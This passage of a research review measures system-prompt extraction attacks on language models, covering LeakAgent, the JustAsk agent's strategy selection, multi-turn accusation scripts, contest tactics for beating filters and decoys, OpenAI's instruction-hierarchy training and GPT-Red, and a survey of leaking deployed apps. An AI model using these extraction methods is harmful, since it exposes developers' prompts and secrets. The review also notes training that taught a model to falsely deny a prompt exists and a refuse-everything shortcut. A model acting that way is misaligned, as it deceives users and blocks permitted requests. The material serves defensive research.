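| GPT-4o | 0.471 | 0.655 | 0.599 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.311 | 0.392 | 0.498 | 0.640 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.489 | 0.527 | 0.512 | 0.530 |

LeakAgent beat the handwritten queries on all six models. Its margin was 0.36 on Mistral 7B and 0.27 on GPT-4o, but only 0.08 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.04 on Claude 3 Haiku. Fuzzing did slightly better than LeakAgent on Llama 3.1 70B.

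Much of the gain also depends on training against the target model. Queries that LeakAgent learned on Llama 3.1 8B lost 26% of their score when Nie and colleagues used them on GPT-4o. That works out to about 0.53, not far above the 0.47 for handwritten queries. An attacker who knows which commercial model a product uses can usually pay for access to the same model and train on it with their own prompts, so needing the right model adds expense but usually doesn't prevent the attack. Training takes a few hours, and some runs fail, depending on the random starting point.

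### Choosing a strategy from the replies

JustAsk, the attacker in *Just Ask*, is a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) that can send messages to the target. Its developers gave it 28 strategies. Fourteen fit into a single message, such as asking for the instructions in a different format, and the other fourteen take several turns, such as starting with a small request and working up to a larger one. The agent writes its own messages and learns which strategies to use on a particular target, but the list of strategies never changes.

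The agent gives each strategy a score and uses the one with the highest:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts with all strategies. The second term is a bonus for strategies that the agent has seldom tried. Suppose that it has made ten attempts using three strategies:

| Strategy | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
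|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| C | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The agent picks C next, although C failed on its only try, because one failure is weak evidence. If C fails again, its score drops to 1.55 and the agent picks B, now at 1.60.

A strategy that the agent has never tried has n = 0 and so an infinite bonus. If the agent followed the rule strictly, it would try all 28 strategies before repeating any, but the experiments allowed it at most 20 attempts per target. Its choices must therefore have depended heavily on its starting estimates or its own reasoning about the target.

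The agent can't see the real prompt, so it judges success by checking whether repeated attempts, and attempts with different strategies, produce replies with similar embeddings. Its run on 41 commercial models used the same test, which a target would pass if it invented the same prompt every time.

### JustAsk against a known prompt

*Just Ask* also compares JustAsk with three other methods on a 1,168-token system prompt whose text the researchers knew. Each method had three attempts per model, and the table gives the highest embedding similarity among them. Wang and colleagues collected the fixed templates for *Raccoon*. The prompt-inversion method, which *Just Ask* labels "Zhang et al.", is a 2024 method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov that infers a prompt from a model's outputs. It is unrelated to the 2023 extraction queries by a different Zhang, with Carlini and Ippolito.

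| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Prompt inversion | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |

The fixed templates did much better on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash, and the two methods tied on Claude Sonnet 4. JustAsk scored 0.026 higher on GPT-4o, but with one prompt and three attempts, that lead could easily be chance. *Just Ask* emphasises that JustAsk's score fell by only 3% from the easiest target to the hardest, compared with 26% for the templates. This is mainly because JustAsk did so much worse than the templates on the easiest target.

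These scores measure embedding similarity, not the share of text copied, so an attacker who scores 0.75 may not have recovered even one sentence word for word. Nie and colleagues rejected this measure for LeakAgent because a reply that obeys the hidden instructions without revealing them can score high. The prompt-inversion row gives a rough idea of the problem, since guessing the prompt from Claude Sonnet 4's outputs scored 0.673, only 0.08 below JustAsk. *Just Ask* acknowledges that most of the prompts its agent recovered are descriptions rather than quotations, so they are semantic leaks at best.

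The developers then removed parts of JustAsk to see what each contributed, using Claude Sonnet 4 and the same measure:

| Version | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| One strategy (asking the model to reflect on itself) | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Full JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

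With three attempts, simply asking worked better than JustAsk. But repeating the plain request didn't improve the result, and JustAsk was ahead by the fifth attempt. Choosing strategies at random reached the same 0.867 by the tenth. On this model, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a variety of strategies, while the selection rule seems to help find a good one sooner.

Another test compared the full agent with the same agent without the strategies or the rule, over three runs of five attempts on each of six models. The full agent scored higher on five models, by between 0.04 (Kimi K2.5) and 0.19 (Llama 4 Scout), and slightly lower on Mistral Large. Scores typically varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between runs, so several of these differences are too small to rely on.

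### A second message

Attackers may get much of the benefit of a conversation without adapting to the model's replies. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, tested ten models with a two-message script. The hidden text consisted of task instructions and two short documents on news, finance, law or medicine. In the first message, they asked an ordinary question and added an extraction request. In the second, which they wrote in advance, they accused the model of forgetting part of its task and repeated the request. They counted a leak if token recall reached 90% for either the instructions or the documents.

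The average leak rate was 17.7% after the first message and 86.2% after the second. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, while Gemini Pro's rose only from 28.7% to 43.2%. If the second message had been an independent try with the same chance of success, about 32% of the hidden texts would have leaked by then (1 − 0.823²).

Agarwal and colleagues varied the script on a smaller sample to find out why it worked:

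| First message | Second message | Leak rate after second message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question only | Accusation only | 21.0% |
| Ordinary question only | Accusation and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request only | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Accusation and request | 86.5% |

Accusing a model of ignoring an earlier request makes it far more likely to leak its context, and the accusation works much better when it is true. One proposed explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way when a user challenges them.

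GPT-4's leak rate jumped after the second message partly because the first message was weak. Wang and colleagues' best single query reached about the same rate against an undefended GPT-4 version of the same period, so a rate that high did not require a second message. But a test limited to one weak message would have made GPT-4 look like the safest of the ten models.

### People in public contests

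Human attackers can invent strategies that are not on any list, and contests show what many of them can achieve. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences through an online game in which each player protected a bank account with a written defence and a secret access code. GPT-3.5 Turbo was supposed to grant access only to someone who entered the code. Other players tried to break in by extracting the code or by getting the model to grant access without it.

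Players could see the attacks others made on their accounts and reuse them, so successful ideas spread. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach changed from direct requests to an elaborate role-play, and then to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handles badly. Toyer and colleagues found that 2,326 of the distinct attacks, about 3%, had probably extracted a code.

They built a benchmark from 569 pairings of an attack with a defence, keeping only those in which the attack had extracted the code from at least two of three reference models. These attacks extracted the code from GPT-4 in 31% of cases, Claude 2.0 in 49% and Llama-2-chat-70B in 82%. The Llama models often revealed the code in long, helpful refusals. Because the benchmark includes only attacks already known to work, these rates can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a typical attack succeeds.

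A capture-the-flag contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security measured outcomes more directly. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). Teams first built defences to protect a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. A defence could combine written instructions with programs that altered or blocked replies, as long as the chatbot still answered ordinary questions. Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted defences, 44 of which the organisers accepted. Teams then attacked one another's defences, practising on random secrets before trying for the real one.

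The 65 attacking teams held 137,063 chats, and 35 of them extracted at least one secret. The contest gives three very different success rates, depending on the unit:

| Unit | Total | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4% |
| Pairings of a team with a defence it attacked | 1,186 | 610 | 51% |
| Defences | 44 | 44 | 100% |

Attackers succeeded more often in longer chats. Based on figures from Debenedetti and colleagues, they obtained the secret in about 3% of single-message chats and 11% of chats with four to seven messages. Some of this difference must come from attackers continuing when a chat was going well and giving up when it wasn't.

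The winning teams relied heavily on studying the model's replies. When a defence contained decoy secrets, they extracted the decoys first and told the model to disregard them. If a filter changed capital letters, they asked for the secret in a coded form that survived the change. Some used the filter to check a guess, since it could change a reply that contained the true secret. A list of attacks written beforehand could include these general ideas, but not the particular decoys or the behaviour of a particular filter.

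### How much adaptation adds

The measured benefit of adaptation depends heavily on the list of queries it is compared with. On GPT-4o, LeakAgent outscored 11 handwritten queries by 0.27, while JustAsk outscored Wang and colleagues' much larger collection by only 0.026. The two studies used different measures, attempts and prompts, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the stronger list in the JustAsk comparison probably accounts for part of the difference.

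A good fixed list of attacks is simpler and more effective than an adaptive attacker against models that give up an undefended prompt fairly readily, as DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash did. Adaptation seems to matter more against models that resist the first few requests, and most when the developer has added defences that the attacker must first work out. The evidence for defended systems comes mainly from the SaTML contest, which used two models that are now old and included no fixed list for comparison. Serpa and colleagues' 2026 test of an adaptive agent also lacked this comparison, so it shows that such attacks still work widely, but not how many of the same models a fixed list would have worked on.

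Fixed lists and adaptive attackers can be combined. *Just Ask* reports that when its developers added Wang and colleagues' templates to the agent's strategies, the agent matched the fixed list on easy targets and did better on hardened ones. A developer testing a product could likewise start with a list, then use an adaptive attacker for whatever the list fails to extract.

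## Developers' own tests and training against leaks

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a written warning nearly stopped leaks from GPT-4 but made little difference to Llama-2-chat. How well a warning works depends largely on whether training taught the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. Outside researchers can only measure how well a model does this, while its developer can also change the training. OpenAI has published its training methods and some of its own test results.

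### The rule

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt extraction and several related attacks work because models often give a user's text the same priority as the developer's. They compared such a model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that models should rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then users' messages, then text returned by tools. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

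Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule in symbols. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the system message. The set of acceptable replies after each role is then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any reply belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the library's system message contains a staff PIN and an instruction never to reveal it. If a reader asks for an answer in French, the model can reply in French without revealing the PIN, so it should follow both instructions. If the reader asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the reader's request.

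The rule protects only what a higher-priority instruction covers. If the system message tells the model to protect only the PIN, the model can follow a request to repeat the rest of the prompt without breaking the rule. A developer can still train the model to refuse such requests by default, as OpenAI did in its first version.

### Training GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic conversations. In the first, the lower-priority instructions were compatible with the higher-priority ones. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second kind, the instructions conflicted, and the model was trained to answer as if it had not seen the lower-priority text.

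To train GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist extraction, the researchers had a language model write requests for the system message, then taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if it could not see one. In one training example, the target answer falsely tells the user that theirs is the first message in the chat. This kind of training can therefore teach a model to deny that hidden text exists, as well as to decline to reveal it. The researchers also trained the model to answer harmless questions about the prompt, such as whether the chatbot can browse the web.

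Wallace and colleagues report that training on instruction hierarchy examples improved defence against system prompt extraction by 63%, compared with a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had similar fine-tuning without those examples. They tested the models with attacks from the Tensor Trust game and counted a reply as a leak if it contained more than half of the individual words in a system prompt.

The 63% is therefore an improvement in a resistance score, not a leak rate. "Improved by 63%" could mean percentage points, in which case the comparison model resisted at most 37% of the attacks, or a relative gain, such as from 50% of attacks resisted to about 82%. The test would also have counted a response as safe if it paraphrased the whole prompt.

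Wallace and colleagues left password extraction out of the training data to see whether the training would carry over to it. The model became more resistant to password extraction and to the other kinds of attack they had left out, with gains of up to 34%. Describing the hierarchy in the system message and ordering the model there not to disclose the prompt worked much less well than training. The trained model also refused more of the harmless questions about its system message. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

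### How IH-Challenge trains a model

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks that OpenAI released in March 2026. Like LeakAgent, it relies on reinforcement learning, but it trains the model under attack. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), describes three ways such training can go wrong. A model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, not because it ranked them wrongly. A language model acting as judge may give the wrong score. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

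The tasks are therefore simple, and a short Python program grades the replies. One round of training works like this:

1. A task provides a high-priority message, such as an order never to reveal a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and the grading program.
2. An attacker model without safety guardrails reads the high-priority message and writes a message for the slot, intended to make the other model break the order.
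3. The model in training replies. The grading program checks the reply, and the attacker uses the result to revise its message. This repeats until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts.
4. The attacker's final message goes into the slot. The model in training produces several replies to it, the program scores them, and the scores determine how the model's weights change.

The attacker's own weights stay fixed throughout. Its messages still get harder to resist, because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

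A model could score perfectly on the PIN and password tasks by refusing whenever it saw a PIN or password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which the system message says, for example, that the password is not confidential. In these tasks, the attacker makes a harmless request look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model without these tasks. The table gives average scores, and higher is better in every column.

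| Training tasks | Resisting attacks | Avoiding needless refusal | Helpfulness on safety-related requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.773 |
| Without the refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.613 |

The version without the refusal tasks was much worse to use, but it resisted attacks slightly better, so anyone who measured only leaks would have preferred it.

### GPT-5-Mini before and after

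Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5-Mini and called the resulting internal model GPT-5-Mini-R. The scores below are shares of attacks resisted, except in the last two rows, which measure chat quality. Gandalf is a public game in which players try to get a password from a chatbot. In Tutor Jailbreak, the user tries to get a maths tutor to give away an answer.

| Test | Before | After |
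|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, user against system message | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Tensor Trust, user against developer message | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gandalf, user against system message | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gandalf, user against developer message | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tutor Jailbreak, user against system message | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| People who refined their attacks | 0.638 | 0.882 |
| Share of chat comparisons won against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
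| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

GPT-5-Mini already resisted nearly all of the attacks in Gandalf, so its score there could not improve much. Its Tensor Trust score had more room to improve, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that both games contain tasks similar to those in the training set. The Tutor Jailbreak scores are therefore stronger evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

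The most demanding test used human attackers. Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers in the United States, who could revise their attacks after seeing the replies. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a model and a task type. The bounty for each combination was $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 in total, and the successful attackers split it. This rewarded persistence on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing what they had found. The workers failed on 63.8% of tasks with GPT-5-Mini and 88.2% with GPT-5-Mini-R. Some of the 19 task types involved no secret and instead tested rules such as replying only in valid JSON or never using emoji.

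Chat quality fell slightly, though OpenAI lists the losses under the heading "No capability regressions". That heading better fits the science and mathematics scores in the same table, which stayed level or rose by a point.

Resistance also declined when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R, which they held fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose during training. The scores in the table therefore measure the model's resistance to particular attackers, and a better attacker could lower them.

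### GPT-Red

OpenAI next trained the attacker and the defending models at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting attacker, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red earns a reward when a defender breaks its own instructions, and the defenders earn one for resisting and completing their original task.

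In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses made it vary its approach. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Most of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model act against its instructions. OpenAI calls the injection direct when the attacker is the user. The direct-injection tasks extend those in IH-Challenge and again include keeping a PIN secret, along with other tasks such as replacing patterns in text. Scores on these tasks can therefore reflect other failures besides leaking the PIN.

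### The published scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety testing, covers two tests of the hierarchy. In the first, which OpenAI calls system prompt extraction, a user tries to obtain a secret from the system prompt. In the second, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" without meeting a condition set in the system message. OpenAI reports that performance on these tests regressed in gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main GPT-5 models, and promises a fix. A newer model can therefore be worse at following the hierarchy than the one it replaces, even when its developer trains it to follow the hierarchy.

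OpenAI's later cards do not continue this series. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no extraction test. Its prompt injection tests cover only attacks through tools, and OpenAI drew them from the same data it used for training. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and added tests with GPT-Red on 3 August. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card for the versions that ChatGPT began using on 6 August, again has no test of extraction or of the wider hierarchy.

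The August results were far better than those for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post announcing the attacker, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a score of 99.99% on the instruction-hierarchy tests.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 percentages are shares of attack attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The average also combines attacks with very different success rates. One type that GPT-Red discovered imitates the model's reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. On a separate benchmark of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.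 GPT-5.6's failure rate of 4.1% on this benchmark is about 80 times the 0.05% average.

A single-message test cannot show whether a model resists attacks that take several turns. In the direct tests of GPT-5.6, the final attack was a single message, and Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks. GPT-4 nearly always resisted the first message of Agarwal and colleagues' script but leaked after the second. Newer models may well resist that script, but this has to be tested with the full script.

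### A PIN and a whole prompt

Most of these tests measure whether a model can protect a short string. The string is an access code in Tensor Trust, a password in Gandalf, and a secret inside the system prompt in the GPT-5 card's extraction test. Of the 19 task types in IH-Challenge, four are about PINs or passwords, and only one, "hide-system", appears from its name to be about the system message as a whole. The clearest exception is the 2024 test that counted a leak when a reply contained more than half of a prompt's words.

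The training method probably explains part of this choice. A Python program can easily check whether a reply contains the digits 2878, but it can't reliably judge whether a reply paraphrases a 1,000-word prompt. Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that a program could not grade objectively. Semantic leaks are therefore hard to include in this kind of training, although the training may still reduce them if the model learns the general rule.

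A model can score high on protecting PINs and still leak the text around them. If the library's chatbot recited its entire prompt except the PIN, a test that searched only for the PIN would record a success. Such a test is also irrelevant to developers who have followed OWASP's advice and removed every password from the prompt, because the prompt no longer contains the kind of secret it checks for.

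A PIN can also be harder to protect than a prompt. An attacker needs only a few characters and can obtain them in pieces or in an altered form. Copying a long prompt takes a long reply, which gives the model or a filter more chances to stop the leak. So the failure rate for PINs could be higher or lower than the rate for whole prompts.

### Repeated attempts

By the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a 1% failure rate gives an attacker with 100 attempts the following chance of at least one success:

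1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

or about 63%. The next table applies the formula to that rate and to the two rates from OpenAI's recent tests, treating Astra's 99.99% as a failure rate of 0.01% per attempt.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

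On these assumptions, cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% makes extraction much harder for a determined individual, but does less to stop someone who can automate thousands of queries.

Guo and colleagues report human attackers' success both per attempt and per task, so the formula can be compared with real results. The predictions below use the attackers' average number of attempts. In the last row, a second copy of the model checked each reply and could block it.

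| Model | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Predicted success per task | Actual success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.4 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 43.1 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

With a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, people still succeeded on more than a third of the tasks. The formula overestimates success in every row, most clearly for GPT-5-Mini-R. This would happen if some tasks were much easier to break than others, or if the number of attempts varied. Rounding could explain the small gap in the last row.

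The outcomes of attempts are also correlated when an attacker repeats a method. If a model refuses a message once, it will probably refuse the same message again, so a hundred copies are much less likely to extract the text than a hundred different messages. The repeated plain request in *Just Ask* illustrated this.

Learning from earlier attempts has the opposite effect. In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacker model a fixed number of queries on IH-Challenge tasks. The attacker either started fresh with each query or saw the result of each query before writing the next. It broke more tasks when it could see the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, so it can underestimate an attacker that learns.

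Some attacks can extract a secret without any single reply revealing it. GPT-Red learned to find a PIN by using each reply to rule out some of the remaining possibilities. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker who could halve the number left with each answer would need at most 14 answers. A test that checked each reply separately for the full PIN could count all 14 as successful defences, even though the attacker had learned the PIN.

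Developers would therefore also have to publish per-prompt rates to show how a model fares against a persistent attacker. OpenAI already does something similar for other attacks. It worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, to estimate how often malicious instructions in files, web pages and other outside content would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. The estimates were 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the instruction hierarchy, the Astra card gives only one figure, 99.99%.

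## Measurements on deployed chatbots and applications

OpenAI knew the PINs that GPT-Red was trying to obtain, so it could check every result. Few companies publish their prompts in full, so people who extract text from a commercial product usually can't check whether it matches the real prompt or the model invented it.

The leak rates that researchers report for real products depend on how they decide whether an extracted prompt is genuine, because a model can make one up. Suppose the library's application sent the model only the reader's question and a page of lending rules. If the reader asked for the system prompt, the model might still produce a paragraph telling a friendly library assistant to be polite and follow the rules. The reader could not tell from the reply alone that nobody at the library had written it.

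### Ways to check an extraction

An outsider can check an extracted prompt by repeating the attack and seeing whether the replies agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to use this agreement to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained. They trained it on 16,000 extractions of prompts they knew, and accepted a guess when the estimate was at least 90%. The share of accepted guesses that were right (the precision) was above 90% for most models and 80% for Alpaca-7B.

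Precision depends on how many of the extractions are genuine to begin with. In these tests every model had a hidden prompt, and the attack recovered most of them. Take an invented check that accepts 80% of genuine extractions and 20% of false ones:

| Genuine share of all extractions | Genuine share of accepted extractions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |

The same check is much less reliable when most extractions are false, so the precision Zhang and colleagues measured may not hold for a group of products in which many models refuse to reveal their prompt or have none.

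Other checks use information from outside the conversation. A researcher can ask the developer whether the extracted text is right, or compare it with a prompt the company has published. Anthropic began publishing prompts for its chat apps in August 2024 (Simon Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). But published prompts are often incomplete. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats.

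xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, publishes prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2025 it blamed a series of antisemitic replies on its system prompt and quoted some of the wording responsible. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a page that collects his posts on the subject, observed that this wording did not appear anywhere in the published history. A researcher who had extracted it earlier and checked it against GitHub would have wrongly concluded that the model invented it.

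Programs that run on the user's own computer sometimes contain their prompts. The software company Piebald runs a script on each release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to extract the prompts from its package. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* listed 515 prompts in June 2026, including tool descriptions and instructions for subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent can call. The copies are exact except for details that the program fills in during a session.

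A second source for Claude Code appeared on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released the tool's source code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Fortune). Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) lists system prompts among the exposed material and quotes Anthropic attributing the release to a packaging error. Researchers can compare a model's replies with these files, although no model leaked anything in this case.

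### Why agreement can mislead

*Just Ask* illustrates its agreement test with two long replies that different strategies drew from the same model. Both replies name the company that made the model, describe the model as helpful, harmless and honest, and explain that it declines harmful requests. Their embedding similarity is 0.891, which *Just Ask* treats as a successful extraction with high confidence.

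Apart from the company's name, those replies would fit almost any commercial chatbot. Developers train their models to describe themselves roughly this way, so a model can give the same account every time whether or not it has a system prompt. In May 2025, Willison reported in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that he had asked Claude Opus 4 what model it was through Anthropic's API, where the chat app's system prompt does not apply. The model still introduced itself as "helpful, harmless, and honest".

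Repeated extraction attempts can also agree because the model drew on the same source outside its prompt. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a slower and more expensive version of Grok 4, obtained what looked like its system prompt. Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. If so, repeating the attack could have retrieved the same page each time, producing matching replies that contained the real system prompt of a different product.

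Agreement between extracted texts is better evidence when it covers long passages of exact wording, or details that a model is unlikely to guess. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried several approaches and got the same detailed set of teaching rules from each. OpenAI had already said that the feature ran on custom system instructions, so there was a prompt to extract. Willison concluded that he probably had the real one, which seems reasonable, although OpenAI did not publish the text for comparison.

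### A survey of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues, who also benchmarked small open models, carried out the largest measurement of deployed applications. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms where people build their own chatbots or agents on top of an existing model: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They selected the applications to cover a range of popularity, function and category.

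They collected extraction queries from open-source security communities and sent each query to each application ten times. If an application's developer had given contact details, they told the developer what they had found and asked whether the text was the system prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the suspected prompt appeared with consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies to the same query and two researchers separately confirmed it from the logs.

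The platforms appear under letters because Yang and colleagues anonymised the results:

| Platform | Applications that leaked, out of 200 | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |
| All | 1,064 of 1,200 | 88.7% |

These are per-prompt rates, since an application counts as leaking if any of the queries works. They are close to the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on undefended models in 2023, although many of these applications had some written protection. Sampling error for 200 applications is at most about five percentage points either way, so it cannot alone explain the gap between platforms D and F. Because the platforms' names are removed, readers cannot connect the gap to a particular model or to a difference in how the platforms operate.

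The survey's seven-in-ten rule would miss most applications that reveal their prompt half the time in response to the best query, unless the developer confirmed the leak. An attacker with ten tries at such an application would almost certainly get the prompt (1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%), but the chance of at least seven successes is only about 17%.

The rule is less likely to catch a model that makes up the same prompt every time, because two reviewers who have never seen the real prompt can judge only whether the text looks right. The published rates combine both methods of verification. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers. Even if all of them had replied and each had confirmed a leak in one application, the other 696 cases would depend on the researchers' judgement.

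Entirely made-up prompts are still less likely here than in tests of bare models, because builders on these platforms normally write instructions for their applications, so nearly every application should have a prompt to reveal. Some developers' reactions also support the findings. After hearing from the researchers, several removed personal information from their prompts or cancelled exposed passwords and keys. One developer invalidated a key for the Chinese mapping service Amap that had been in the prompt of a popular travel planner, which is much stronger evidence of a real leak than ten similar replies.

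### What the leaked prompts contained

Every leaked prompt contained the application's task instructions and rules, enough for someone to copy what the application did. Few contained more sensitive material. The application counts below are approximate because Yang and colleagues give only percentages.

| Content | Share of leaked prompts | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | 100% | 1,064 |
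| Workflow details, such as tool names and inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
| Material from private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private addresses for services | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal instructions for the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

The personal details included names, phone numbers and home addresses. Most of the internal instructions came from Platform A and set out its rules for resisting attacks, which could help someone get around those rules.

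Following OWASP's advice to keep secrets out of the prompt would have protected the 17 or so applications with exposed keys, but it would not have stopped anyone from copying an application. Many developers who replied were surprised that a user could obtain the prompt, so they may not have thought of keeping anything out of it.

All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four gave no formal rating. Under OpenAI's public bug bounty policy, which Yang and colleagues quote, model safety issues are not discrete bugs that a company can fix directly. When the researchers published in June 2026, they were still waiting to hear what the platforms would change.

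### Instructions not to disclose

In about 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts, the prompt included an instruction not to reveal it. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. But the 52% figure alone is not enough to tell whether the instructions made a difference, because it leaves out the applications that did not leak.

Of the 1,064 applications that leaked, about 553 had an instruction and 511 did not. Another 136 did not leak, so the researchers could not read their prompts to see how many had an instruction. The table gives three possibilities for that number.

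| Non-leaking applications with an instruction | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 136 | 100% | 79% |
| 71 of 136 | 89% | 89% |
| 136 of 136 | 80% | 100% |

In the top row, applications with an instruction leak more often than those without. In the middle row, the instruction makes no difference, and in the bottom row, every application that kept its prompt private had an instruction. All three rows fit the published figures. Even with the missing number, we could not tell whether the instruction affects leakage, because developers who write such instructions might also choose different models or have more valuable prompts.

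The survey does set a limit on how well the instructions could have worked, because even in the bottom row, 80% of applications with an instruction leaked. In Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-4, by contrast, a warning cut the success rate of the best single query to 3%. Yang and colleagues could try many queries on each application, and the builders' warnings or the platforms' models may have been weaker. Whatever the reason for the difference, a warning that works in a test on one model is poor evidence that a typical application is safe.

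### The 41 models in *Just Ask*

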